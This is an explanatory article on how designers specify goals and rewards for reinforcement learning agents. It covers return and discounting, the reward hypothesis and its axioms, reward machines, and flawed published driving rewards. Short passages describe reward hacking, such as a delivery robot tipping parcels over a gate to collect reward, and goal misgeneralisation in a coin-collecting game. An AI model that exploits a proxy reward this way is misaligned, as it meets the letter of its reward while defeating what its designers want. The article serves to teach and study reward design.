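# Defining goals and progress signals for reinforcement learning agents

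## What the designer gives the agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error, without being shown the right actions. After the agent acts, it receives a number called the reward, and its aim is to collect as much reward as it can. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions which led to high rewards become more likely. In the university lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox lists Go, chess, poker, StarCraft, the cooling of data centres, and the fine-tuning of large language models (the programs behind chatbots) among the method's successes. In each case, someone had to decide what would earn reward.

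### Once round the loop

At each step, a wheeled robot delivering parcels in a town receives an observation, such as a camera image and its position on the map. It then takes an action, such as changing speed or direction. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent's control, changes in response. The robot then receives a reward and a new observation, and the next step begins. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy, written π. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and learning means changing the numbers inside it. The sequence of situations, actions and rewards in one run is a trajectory.

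By convention, the code that computes the reward belongs to the environment, even though it may run on a chip inside the robot. This is because the reward defines the task, and an agent that could change its reward at will would no longer have a set task.

A single reward covers a single step. What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over a whole run, with later rewards usually counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. In the notation of Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, the return from the start of a run is:

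G₀ = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose the robot receives a reward of 0 on each of its first two steps and 1 on the third, when it reaches the customer's door. With γ = 0.9, the return is 0 + (0.9 × 0) + (0.9 × 0.9 × 1) = 0.81. One more step would have reduced the return to 0.729. Chance events on the street also affect the return, so the goal of training is to maximize the expected return, which is the average over all the runs that a policy might produce.

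Choosing the discount factor γ is part of setting the goal, even if it feels like a technical adjustment. In Murphy's account, discounting keeps the return finite when a task might go on for ever, and it gives the agent a reason to finish sooner. With γ = 1 and no other penalty for time, a robot that circles the block before delivering earns as much as one that drives straight there. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Values in between set a horizon. An agent that expects to last about T steps can use γ = 1 − 1/T, so at ten steps a second, a discount factor of 0.95 corresponds to two seconds. That is far too short for a ten-minute delivery, which takes 6,000 steps, because a reward of 1 at the door would be worth only about 2 × 10⁻¹³⁴ when the robot leaves the depot.

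Some tasks end, like a single delivery, and Murphy calls these episodic. Others, like keeping a warehouse tidy, may never end; these are continual tasks, and there the average reward per step replaces the sum. (Other fields have their own words for much the same quantity. Knox's lecture matches return with utility in utility theory, with fitness in evolutionary algorithms, and with cost, sign reversed, in control theory.)

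The designer gives the agent a reward function, a discount factor and a set of situations to practise in. People tend to forget the practice situations when they talk about specifying a goal.

### Four meanings of "the robot's goal"

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a mathematical paper on when rewards can express goals, separately treats the case in which a designer holds the preferences and the learning agent maximises the reward. In this case, which is common in practice, the word "goal" can refer to any of the following.

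| | Where it exists | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| True objective | In what the designer wants, written down or not | The parcel reaches the right person promptly and intact, and nobody gets hurt |
| Proxy reward | In the code that runs during training | +1 when the parcel's tag registers at the customer's door, −0.01 for each minute taken |
| Performance metric | In the figures by which people judge the trained robot | Share of parcels logged at the door within 30 minutes |
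| Goal pursued | Nowhere in writing; people infer it from behaviour | Perhaps "take the parcel to the nearest green doormat" |

The gap between the true objective and the proxy reward is well known. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) writes r* for a reward that expresses the designer's preferences over outcomes, and r̂ for the proxy that the agent optimises because r* is unknown to it. The delivery robot can get its +1 by tipping the parcel over the gate, because the tag registers at the door and the code doesn't check whether the contents are broken. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent performs well by r̂ but badly by r*.

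The metric and the reward can rank policies differently even when both look sensible. An erratic policy might deliver half its parcels in 10 minutes and the other half in 40, and a steady policy might always take 29. Without discounting, the erratic policy averages 25 minutes and earns 0.75 per parcel, while the steady one earns 0.71, so training favours the erratic policy. But the erratic policy scores 50% on the company's 30-minute metric, and the steady one scores 100%. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) defines a performance metric as a function that assigns a score to each policy, and notes that different metrics typically rank policies differently and have different optimal policies.

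A metric is a second attempt to write down the true objective, and it can omit the same things as the reward. If both measure only whether parcels arrive on time, a smashed parcel can still count as a success, and nobody will notice the problem from the figures.

Suppose the reward had no flaw, but every customer in the training streets happened to own a green doormat. A robot that has learned "go to the customer's door" and one that has learned "go to the green mat" would make the same trips and earn the same return. Both would also score excellently on the metric measured on those streets, so neither training nor the metric would distinguish them. In a new district where only the customer's neighbour has a green mat, the second robot would deliver the parcel to the neighbour. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. It differs from a breakdown of skill because the robot still steers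 round prams and crosses roads competently.

The doormat example is invented, but real agents have shown the same effect. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the standard case, a video game in which the agent received reward if and only if it collected a coin. The coin was normally at the end of the level. When it was elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that training an agent on a reward does not guarantee that it will pursue that reward. A robot may have both a faulty reward and a misgeneralised goal.

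The table's last row calls for caution because the goal pursued is a hypothesis about behaviour, whereas anyone can open the file that contains the reward or the metric. People test the hypothesis by changing the surroundings (moving the mat or the coin) and watching what the agent does. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) accordingly describes a model that behaves "as though" it were optimising an unintended goal. The formal definitions are also unfinished. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), one existing attempt defines goal-directedness precisely but leaves open how low the true reward must fall before the behaviour counts as a failure.

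### Why a rare reward teaches slowly

A robot that receives +1 at the door and zero everywhere else has a sparse reward. If it also receives a small amount for each metre it moves towards the door, the reward is dense. Sparse rewards are easy to state and leave less room for mistakes about what success is, but the agent may rarely receive a nonzero reward.

Many algorithms for training language models run the policy several times on the same problem, compare the returns, and make the actions from the better runs more likely. If every run fails, every return is zero, so no run is better than another and the network gets no useful update. This happens more often on longer tasks. If a route has 20 junctions with two exits each, only one of them right, an untrained robot that chooses at random and cannot turn back will arrive about once in a million runs. With 30 junctions, it will arrive about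 once in a billion. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) describes the same exponential decline, and in its simulated task a single success took more than 12 million samples.

When the agent does succeed, it receives a single reward after a long series of actions, and the algorithm must determine which actions contributed to it. This is the credit assignment problem. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents on long tasks, observes that a single reward at the end becomes sparser and noisier per step as tasks lengthen.

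How much an agent learns from a reward for success depends heavily on how often it succeeds at the start. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained video-generating models to solve puzzles with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. On mazes, 1,000 training steps raised the model's success rate from 66.1% to 72.9%. On FlowFree, a puzzle about joining coloured dots, the rate rose only from 2.4% to 2.5%.

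*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) studied the extreme case, in which the agent never earns a reward. The task was to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a named tip, where the graph had ten branches of ten nodes each. A small language model (1.5 billion parameters) never produced a correct path during training and learned nothing. Three methods designed for scarce rewards were more elaborate but did no better.

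Part of that failure comes from how two of the methods score each intermediate step. They finish the problem many times from before and after the step and measure the change in success rate. These scores provide dense reward only if some attempts succeed. If none do, both rates are zero and so is the score, which leaves the reward as sparse as before. Prakash and Buvanesh then had a stronger model, which could often solve the task, finish the problems instead. At least half of the steps now received non-zero scores, but the small model still failed, often lapsing into repeated characters. They suspect that the stronger model's behaviour was too unlike the small model's.

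A simpler change worked. Mixing in an equal share of easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes, enabled the model to solve the hard ones with the same learning algorithm. The choice of easy graphs mattered. Practice on graphs with only two branches taught the model to explore two branches and then commit to an answer, which is useless when there are ten. These results come from one small model on one artificial puzzle, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to other settings, although the arithmetic behind the zero scores will.

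When the solve rate stays flat, Verma (2026) recommends first checking whether the task is reachable at all, in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook of failed training runs. That seems right. Reachability depends on both the agent and the task, and counting how often reward arrives will not establish it. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) found that making the reward for a task denser could lower the success rate, and concluded that sparsity is not a reliable indicator of difficulty.

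### Progress on the task, progress of the learner

The distance left to the door is a progress signal that measures how far the robot has come within one delivery and resets with the next parcel. Another kind measures the learner's progress over its lifetime, such as the monthly change in its failure rate.

An agent's progress within a task can differ from its progress as a learner. A robot that has mastered its route makes perfect progress on every trip but is no longer improving. Suppose a second robot is learning to climb a staircase of twelve steps. In its first week it climbs two before falling, and in its fourth week it climbs nine. Every run fails, so a sparse reward for reaching the top would be zero throughout, even though the robot is improving. Signals of progress within a task help an agent finish that task, while signals about the learner can help decide which task it should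 practise next, a decision that the ordinary loop leaves to the designer.

### Ill-defined and open-ended objectives

Ill-defined and open-ended objectives are different, though people often confuse them. An objective is ill-defined when there is no agreed test of success. A robot told to "hand over the parcel politely" finishes within a minute, but two honest observers may disagree about whether it was polite. An objective is open-ended when no success is final. For "find a larger prime number than any yet known", a computer can test each answer, but every success leaves a larger prime to find.

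An objective can be both ill-defined and open-ended ("keep becoming more useful to the neighbourhood") or neither ("bring parcel 12 to flat 4"). An ill-defined objective needs a person or an automatic method to judge results. An open-ended one needs a supply of new goals that the agent can learn to reach, and a way to tell whether the agent is still making progress. A task that runs forever is not necessarily open-ended. A thermostat runs continually, for example, but has nothing new to achieve after the first day.

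Open-endedness also makes learning harder to define. *Subjective functions* (2025) points out that learning differs from other kinds of change in that it is improvement as measured by some objective function. Without a fixed external task, it is unclear what that function should be. The paper proposes defining it by features of the agent, so that the standard for improvement depends on the agent's own state.

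Work on a new task follows a rough order. The designer first asks whether a reward can express the goal, then writes one and checks it, and perhaps adds signals of partial progress. If nobody can write the rule, a model of human judgement may have to supply the reward, and work without a simple right answer needs graders. Any of these signals may stop matching the goal when the agent optimises it strongly, so the designer has to check for that before trusting the result. Attempts to reproduce how children develop also require letting agents choose their own goals and measuring progress that has no end point. These steps come last because they remove the fixed task on which the earlier ones rely.

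## Deciding whether the goal can be written as a reward

Before writing a reward function, a designer should check that some reward function could capture the goal. In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed that one always can. According to his reward hypothesis, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. Much of the field assumed this was true. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Michael Bowling, John Martin, David Abel and Will Dabney proved that a goal can be captured by a Markov reward if and only if the preferences behind the goal obey five axioms. A Markov reward, the usual kind, depends only on the agent's latest observation and action.

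### Five conditions on a goal

In this proof, a goal is a ranking of histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. The world is uncertain, so the ranking also has to cover gambles, such as a 90% chance of a prompt delivery and a 10% chance of a late one. Four of the axioms come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

Completeness requires that every pair of options be comparable. Someone offered an apple or a banana must either prefer one or like both equally.

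Transitivity rules out circular preferences. Someone who prefers coffee to tea, cocoa to coffee and tea to cocoa would pay a penny for each swap and, after three swaps, have the original drink and three fewer pennies.

Independence means that mixing two options with the same alternative doesn't change which one you prefer. Suppose you prefer an apple to a banana. One ticket pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails, and another pays a banana on heads and the same chocolate on tails. You must prefer the apple ticket, however the coin is weighted. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, explain this intuitively by supposing that the coin has already landed but you haven't seen it. If it shows tails, your choice makes no difference, and if it shows heads, you want the apple.

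Continuity requires that if you prefer £100 to £10 and £10 to nothing, you value some chance of winning £100 exactly as much as getting £10 for certain.

Temporal γ-indifference is the new axiom, and it concerns time. Suppose you would enjoy a concert more than a film, and either one might come after an hour in a queue. The axiom requires the queue to multiply the difference in value between the two evenings by some factor γ between 0 and 1, and to do the same to the difference between any other two evenings. If γ is 1 and a coin toss will decide between concert and film, you don't mind which of them has the queue in front of it. If γ is a half, the concert after a queue beats the film after a queue by half as much as before. The queue may never reverse your preference. In symbols, for a step t and any two continuations A and B:

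u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Here u is the value of a history and t·A means "t, then A". (The original axiom says the same thing using only gambles, because the numbers u have yet to be constructed at that point.)

If a ranking satisfies all five axioms, there is a reward r(t) and a discount factor γ(t) for each step such that:

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

An empty history has value 0. The value of any other history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted value of the rest, h. Applying this rule backwards from the door gives the earlier three-step delivery the same return as before.

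The theorem guarantees that expected return ranks every gamble exactly as the goal does. The preferences determine the reward, apart from the choice of unit, and the discount factor, which may differ from step to step. Bowling and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm for building the reward from the preferences. But the theorem only establishes that a suitable reward exists, so a designer may still write a different one, or the agent may fail to learn from it even if the designer gets it right.

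### When the past matters

Suppose a cleaning robot alternates between two rooms, each with a left door and a right door that both lead to the other room. Its owner wants it to always use the left door or always use the right door, and doesn't mind which.

No Markov reward based on the room and the door can express this goal. An optimal policy takes a best action in each state, and the best actions in one room don't depend on which of several equally good actions the robot takes in the other. If left-left and right-right are both optimal, then left is a best action in the first room and right is a best action in the second. A robot that goes left in the first room and right in the second therefore takes a best action in both, so left-right is optimal too.

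Accepting slightly suboptimal behaviour doesn't help here. Together, left-left and right-right use each door once, and so do left-right and right-left. The two pairs therefore have the same total return, so the two acceptable policies can't both have higher returns than both unacceptable ones.

In 2021, Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some goals cannot be written as a Markov reward. One of their examples asks for different actions in two rooms. Swapping the door labels in one room turns this into the puzzle of choosing the same door in both. They also mention "always move in the same direction" on a grid. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* traces the failure to the fifth axiom. In the second room, left is better than right if the robot went left in the first room, and worse if it went right, so an earlier step reverses a preference.

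The designer can fix this by adding memory to the state, in this case the last door the robot used. The reward can then be 1 whenever the robot keeps to the same side and 0 otherwise. "Second room, last went left" and "second room, last went right" become different states, so they can have different best actions.

The same repair works for some attitudes to risk. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses to receive 0 or 1. If its designer cares most about a steady total, the agent should choose the number it didn't receive, so that the total is always 1. It can only do that if it remembers the first number.

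With unlimited memory, the first four axioms are enough to write the goal as a reward. After each step t, the designer gives a reward equal to the change in the value of the whole history so far, u(h·t) − u(h), and these rewards add up to the right total. However, the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so an agent that remembers everything would almost never see the same state twice. In practice, the designer needs to find the few facts about the past that the goal depends on.

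Abel and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that takes a complete description of a small environment and a set of acceptable policies, and either returns a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They tried it on 200 random sets of policies for each setting, in environments with a handful of states and actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. People don't choose their goals at random, so these shares don't show how often real goals can't be written as rewards. They also found that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments without any single reward that works in both. This seems more worrying for practice, because a reward that is right for one building may need changing for the next.

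### Rewarding the answer

On one reading, the hypothesis always holds, because every behaviour is optimal under some reward. For any policy, giving the agent a reward of 1 each time it does what that policy would do, and 0 otherwise, makes following the policy optimal.

To write this reward, the designer must already know the right action for every situation, and could program those actions into the robot and skip the training. A reward is useful when it is easier to state than the behaviour it leads to. In Go, for example, the rule for who has won is short, but nobody could have written down the best move in every position. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* argues similarly for defining goals by outcomes, because an agent whose goal is simply a policy has nothing left to work out.

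### Goals that memory cannot repair

Suppose the delivery robot's owner insists that no gain in punctuality can justify any increase in the chance of injuring someone. The owner prefers a prompt delivery to a late one, and a late one to an injury. Continuity then requires some gamble between a prompt delivery and an injury to be exactly as good as a certain late delivery. No such gamble exists, because the owner prefers the late delivery if the chance of injury is above zero, however small, and the prompt delivery if it is zero.

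*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) works out what can replace a single number in such cases. It builds on a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner, who showed that if preferences satisfy the three classical axioms other than continuity, an ordered list of numbers can represent them. These lists are compared like words in a dictionary, so the second number matters only when the first is tied. For a single unacceptable outcome, two numbers are enough. The first depends on the probability of avoiding that outcome, and the second measures everything else.

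Before adopting an absolute priority, designers can check what it would literally require. A robot that put avoiding injury above everything else would take a three-hour detour to cut the chance of injury by one in a trillion, and it might never leave the depot. Most people who say "safety first" would accept some trade-off if pressed. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that goals which permit no trade-off may be uncommon in practice, and that a simpler scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. If there are finitely many policies to choose from, a large enough penalty for injury makes the same policy optimal as an absolute priority would.

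Completeness fails when two values are incomparable. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) gives the examples of happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and eating breakfast. Incomparability differs from indifference. Someone indifferent between two jobs would take whichever one added £10 to the salary, whereas someone who finds them incomparable may still be unable to choose. A reward function can't represent incomparability, because any two numbers can be compared. The agent still has to act, so in practice the reward will decide between the options, and the danger is that the designer writes in a ranking that nobody decided on.

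Skalse and Abate prove in *The Reward Hypothesis is False* that no scalar Markov reward can express certain multi-objective, risk-averse, and "modal" tasks. Modal tasks concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. This result doesn't contradict the theorem of Bowling and colleagues, since a goal with no Markov reward must break one of their axioms or assumptions. If the axioms are requirements of rationality, a goal that breaks them needs rethinking, but if they are only convenient assumptions, the designer needs something other than a single reward.

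### Whether one number is enough

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. They also held that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. This claim about what a reward can express is separate from whether training on reward will produce general intelligence. They regarded methods with several objectives as solutions to special cases, and preferred a general solution to all of them.

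In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that lists of rewards are more general than single rewards, because a single reward is a list with one entry. They add that a weighted sum can't favour every reasonable compromise. Suppose three policies score as follows for speed and care: 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4. With a weight of w on speed and 1 − w on care, the balanced policy always scores 4. At least one of the other two always scores 5 or more, so no weights favour the balanced policy.

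This example is less decisive than it looks. Tossing a coin each morning to choose between the two lopsided policies gives an average of 5 for speed and 5 for care, which beats the balanced policy on both. Someone who still prefers the balanced policy must care about each day, not just the average. The designer can write a scalar reward that favours the balanced policy by keeping the day's two totals in the state and rewarding the agent with the lower one each evening.

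Vamplew and colleagues also point out that animals have many drives, and that the value of food relative to water changes with hunger and thirst. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, also criticise the reward hypothesis, but they reject this argument against it because a fixed formula can combine many drives into one number, and if the weights depend on hunger, hunger can be part of the state. They think the real difficulty is that many drives work as limits to stay within, such as a survivable body temperature, rather than as quantities to maximise.

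The practical case for separate rewards seems stronger to a team whose priorities may change. An agent that learns about speed, care and energy use separately can quickly switch to a new trade-off, while one that has seen only their weighted sum has no basis for doing so. Separate scores also show what the agent gave up, and for what, when something goes wrong. Vamplew and colleagues consider this an ethical requirement for systems that affect the public. These advantages would remain even if a single number could express every goal.

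### Choosing a language for the objective

Two descriptions of a goal can rank behaviour the same way but differ in how easy they are to work with. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares "eat out less" with "cook at home more". The second is easier to plan from, because it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid. Designers of agents face a similar choice between descriptions of a goal.

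| Language | For the delivery robot | What speaks for it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal state | Parcel 12 is in flat 4 | Short and easy to check | Does not rank the ways of failing |
| Scalar reward | +1 at the door, −0.01 a minute | Ranks every outcome and suits standard algorithms | Needs an exchange rate between all the things that matter |
| Constraint | As many parcels as possible, with at most one scrape a month on average | A limit can be easier to state than a price | The best policy may have to act at random |
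| Several rewards | Separate scores for speed, care and energy | The trade-off stays visible and adjustable | Someone still has to choose the trade-off |
| Reward machine | Collect the parcel, ring the bell, then hand it over | Handles order and memory | Needs a reliable detector for each event |

A goal state is the simplest of these, and it is easy to turn into a reward. The designer rewards the agent for finishing in the goal state, and discounting makes the reward worth more the sooner the agent gets there. But not every reward can be turned into a goal state. If the owner wants the robot to take a scenic detour, no description of the final state will make the detour optimal, because a shorter route ends in the same place.

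Constraints are attractive because a company may know how many accidents it will tolerate without knowing how many parcels it would give up to avoid one. But they can break independence. Suppose a depot allows an average of one scrape a month. Fast driving delivers 100 parcels a day with two scrapes a month, and careful driving delivers 60 with half a scrape. Fast driving exceeds the limit, so the depot prefers careful driving. Now suppose the van stays parked on half the days, chosen at random. Fast driving then averages 50 parcels a day with one scrape a month, which is within the limit, and careful driving averages only 30 parcels. The depot now prefers fast driving, even though both options changed in the same way.

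The best policy in this example is to drive fast on a random third of the days and carefully on the rest, which averages 73 parcels and exactly one scrape. A scalar Markov reward in a finite environment always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, so it can't make this mixture the only optimal policy. Shakerinava and colleagues show that an absolute priority avoids this problem because it violates continuity but satisfies independence.

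A reward machine is a small diagram of stages with rules for moving between them. The delivery robot starts in the stage "no parcel". Collecting the parcel moves it to "carrying", ringing the bell moves it to "waiting", and then handing over the parcel earns a reward of 1. Handing it over before ringing the bell earns nothing. The current stage becomes part of the state, so the agent remembers exactly what the task requires. The two-room problem needs only three stages: "no door yet", "last went left" and "last went right".

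*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that reward machines can describe the same patterns as regular expressions, the search patterns that programmers use on text. They can't express conditions on an infinite sequence, such as "keep returning to the charger forever". A formal language called linear temporal logic can express these conditions with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

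Temporal logic isn't better for every purpose, because a formula is either true or false of a run and can't record that one successful delivery was slightly quicker than another. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compared 17 ways of specifying objectives by the policy rankings each can produce. Reward machines and temporal logic can each express tasks that the other can't. The paper found no language that was both more expressive than the rest and straightforward to optimise with current techniques.

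Scalar Markov reward remains the usual choice largely because it simplifies computation. An algorithm can work out the value of each state from the values of the states that follow it, without looking at the past. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) nevertheless argues for eliminating reward functions, on the grounds that maximising reward makes an agent's behaviour impossible to interpret. For most designers, it makes more sense to start with a scalar reward, add memory if the goal depends on the past, and switch to a different formal language if the goal contains a hard limit or a trade-off that nobody is ready to settle.

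### Goals and rewards in the hands of non-experts

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested the plausible assumption that ordinary people find goals easier to specify than rewards. The study recruited 30 people online, 21 of whom had never taken a course in AI. The tasks involved a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks, and a self-driving car that had to carry a passenger and charge its battery.

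Fifteen participants watched videos of a behaviour and tried to specify an objective that would produce it. Each participant specified both goals and rewards, in varying order. For a goal, they selected the facts that should be true at the end. For a reward, they filled in a table of points for taking particular actions when particular facts were true. The researchers checked each goal against the correct list of facts and ran a planning algorithm on each reward to see whether it reproduced the behaviour in the video.

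Only 18% of the goals were correct, compared with 47% of the rewards. The most common mistake with goals was to include facts that were true only along the way, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot had put it down by the end. The researchers then added animations showing when facts stopped being true, and tried again with five people. 73% of the goals and 67% of the rewards were correct, a difference of one answer out of 15. In another variant, 15 people gave points only for facts, not actions, and 67% of the goals and 67% of the rewards were correct.

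The large gap in the first experiment therefore probably reflects the interface more than any talent for writing rewards. The scoring also favoured rewards somewhat. A reward counted as correct even if it also allowed other, equally good behaviours, while a goal with a missing fact counted as wrong. Without those lenient cases, the share of correct rewards falls from 47% to 38%, which is still about twice the share of correct goals.

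People still strongly preferred goals. In the first experiment, 87% found goals easier to specify than rewards. Rewards took about 80% longer to write, and participants rated their workload at 12.7 out of 20, compared with 9.4 for goals. A separate group of 15 saw a finished goal or reward and picked the matching behaviour from three videos. They were right 93% of the time with goals and 91% with rewards, and neither time nor workload differed significantly.

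Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and the tasks were much simpler than real ones. Participants could see every relevant fact on one screen, nothing happened by chance, and the agent couldn't get stuck in a loop. Participants were also copying a behaviour they had just watched, whereas a designer usually has to write a reward for behaviour nobody has seen yet.

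## Writing a reward function by hand and checking it

A designer who has settled on a scalar reward usually starts by listing what the agent should do. A self-driving car, for example, might need to arrive quickly, avoid traffic and tolls, drive smoothly and hit nothing. Turning that list into a reward takes several steps, and even specialists often get them wrong. Much of the evidence comes from driving, because researchers have checked published driving rewards one by one.

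### From a list of wishes to one number

In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) begin by asking why each thing the designer wants matters, and then why that reason matters. For a driving agent, avoiding traffic saves time, avoiding tolls saves money, and smooth driving spares the passenger discomfort. Repeating the question a few times reduces a long list to four items: time, cost, collisions and discomfort.

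Each outcome then needs a measurement that is available during training. Trip time and cost are easy to measure. Comfort is harder, because a driver who brakes late but safely can frighten a passenger without jolting them. For collisions, Shi and Knox suggest measuring peak acceleration or jerk (how quickly acceleration changes). That looks like a poor choice, because it would penalize a car for braking hard to avoid a child.

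Even progress is hard to express as a reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* points out that if the reward is the share of the route completed, a taxi that always stops halfway gets the same average reward as one that finishes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Most commuters would much prefer the taxi that cancels.

The outcomes also need a common unit so that they can be added together. Money is the obvious candidate, and it can cover even deaths, because government agencies already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million. If carrying a passenger is worth $1 per km, one death cancels the benefit of 11.6 million km of driving.

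Where no prices exist, the designer has to choose weights. Shi and Knox do this with would-you-rather questions, such as whether you would rather pay $4 and arrive in 30 minutes or pay nothing and arrive in 40. Someone who would pay values those ten minutes at $4 or more, and might be asked about $8 next. Each answer rules out a large part of the remaining possible weights, so the number of questions grows only a little faster than the number of outcomes.

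The method skips any question that earlier answers have already settled, so the answers can't contradict one another. This saves effort, but it also means one careless answer can permanently rule out the right weights without anyone noticing. Repeating a few questions would be an easy precaution.

### Endings, time steps and discounts

The weighted sum is only part of the goal. The discount factor, the ending conditions and the length of a step can also change which behaviour is best.

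Suppose a car loses 1 point for each minute of a 30-minute trip and 5 points for a crash, and a crash ends the run. A car that arrives loses 30 points, while one that crashes in the first minute loses only 6. If the per-minute penalty continued until minute 30 even after a crash, crashing would lose 35 points and arriving would score better. Because the total depends on how long a run lasts, adding a constant to every step's reward is harmless only if all runs last equally long.

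Runs also stop because the simulator's time limit expires, and the algorithm should treat this differently from a crash. It should count future rewards as zero after a crash, but a task cut off by the time limit would have continued, so Knox advises including an estimate of the rewards that would have followed.

When an agent receives a reward at every step, the length of a step affects how quickly the reward adds up. One published driving reward gave up to 5 points every tenth of a second for driving at the best speed and subtracted 10 for a collision, so a fifth of a second at that speed was enough to offset a crash.

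With steps of that length, even a discount factor of 0.99 means that a crash a minute away barely counts. Knox distinguishes the discount factor that is part of the goal from the one an algorithm uses to keep learning stable. For tasks that end, Knox recommends leaving the goal undiscounted, even if the algorithm uses discounting. Reward clipping is also worth checking for, because an algorithm that cuts all rewards to between −1 and 1 turns a penalty of a million for a collision into a penalty of 1.

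### Reward outcomes, not methods

Two standard textbooks, one by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig and the other by Sutton and Andrew Barto, give almost the same advice about what to reward. Knox phrases it as "Specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them."

A robot on a grid should reach a goal square as fast as possible. Taking away 1 point per move works, because the return is then minus the number of moves. Giving 1 point for each move towards the goal lets the robot earn points for ever by stepping back and forth. Taking away 1 point for each wrong move works only if the designer knows which moves are wrong. If someone moves the goal, or the designer has overlooked a wall, the robot learns the wrong route.

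Designers break the rule because a reward for outcomes alone is often sparse. They add points for things that good drivers do, which is called reward shaping. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* examined 19 papers from respected venues and found shaping in 13 of them. The reward functions in those 13 papers penalised leaving the centre of the lane, changing lanes, turning the steering wheel, and in one case having the turn signal on. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a wobbling cyclist.

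Outcomes the designer cares about can also conflict. For example, a penalty for fuel use discourages accelerating, even to escape danger. But if the weights are right, any trade between fuel and safety that raises the return is one the designer wants. This isn't guaranteed for trades that involve lane-keeping, because nobody wants lane-keeping for its own sake. This distinction isn't always clear, though. Some US states require drivers to keep right unless they are passing, so a reward for keeping right may measure compliance with the law.

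Hints about method are easier to defend when the designer writes them as a separate function, and some kinds are proven to leave the best policies unchanged. None of the eight shaped rewards that the survey examined in detail was written as a separate function or came with such a proof. Such hints remain in use. For example, *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists rewards for heading alignment and for keeping a time gap behind the car in front.

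### The parked-car test

A simple way to check a reward function is to score two runs that everybody would rank in the same order and see whether the scores match that order. Suppose a car earns 1 point per km on a 20 km trip and loses 5 points for a crash. It scores 10 − 5 = 5 if it crashes halfway and 0 if it stays parked. Almost anyone would rather leave the car parked than send it to a certain crash, but this reward ranks the crash higher.

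A penalty of 11 would correct that ranking, since crashing halfway would then score −1. But it would still be far too small, because the car would choose to drive even at a high risk of crashing. The indifference point, the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return, shows how high.

If the crash penalty is C and the car crashes once every K km on average, then over K km it earns K points and loses C, while a parked car earns 0. Driving and parking score the same when C = K, so anyone who would tolerate at most one crash per K km needs a penalty of about K.

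The survey reaches the same place through probabilities. Let p be the share of trips that succeed, with the rest ending in a crash halfway. Driving ties with parking when

20p + (10 − C)(1 − p) = 0

With C = 110, p is 5/6, so there are five successful trips for each crash. That is 5 × 20 km plus the 10 km before the crash, or 110 km per crash, as expected.

The survey used police-reported collisions to estimate how often human drivers crash. It estimates that drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 crash roughly once every 2,000 km. A penalty of 5 would have to be about 400 times larger to hold an agent to even that standard, and 37 times larger still to match the same teenagers when sober.

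The published rewards did no better. Nine of the 19 papers gave enough detail for the test, and seven of those nine reward functions ranked crashing halfway along a route above staying parked. The original reward for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gave about 501 points for crashing halfway along a 1 km route and 0 for staying put. It gave 1 point per metre travelled, and its collision penalty was the damage, measured from 0 to 1, multiplied by 0.00002.

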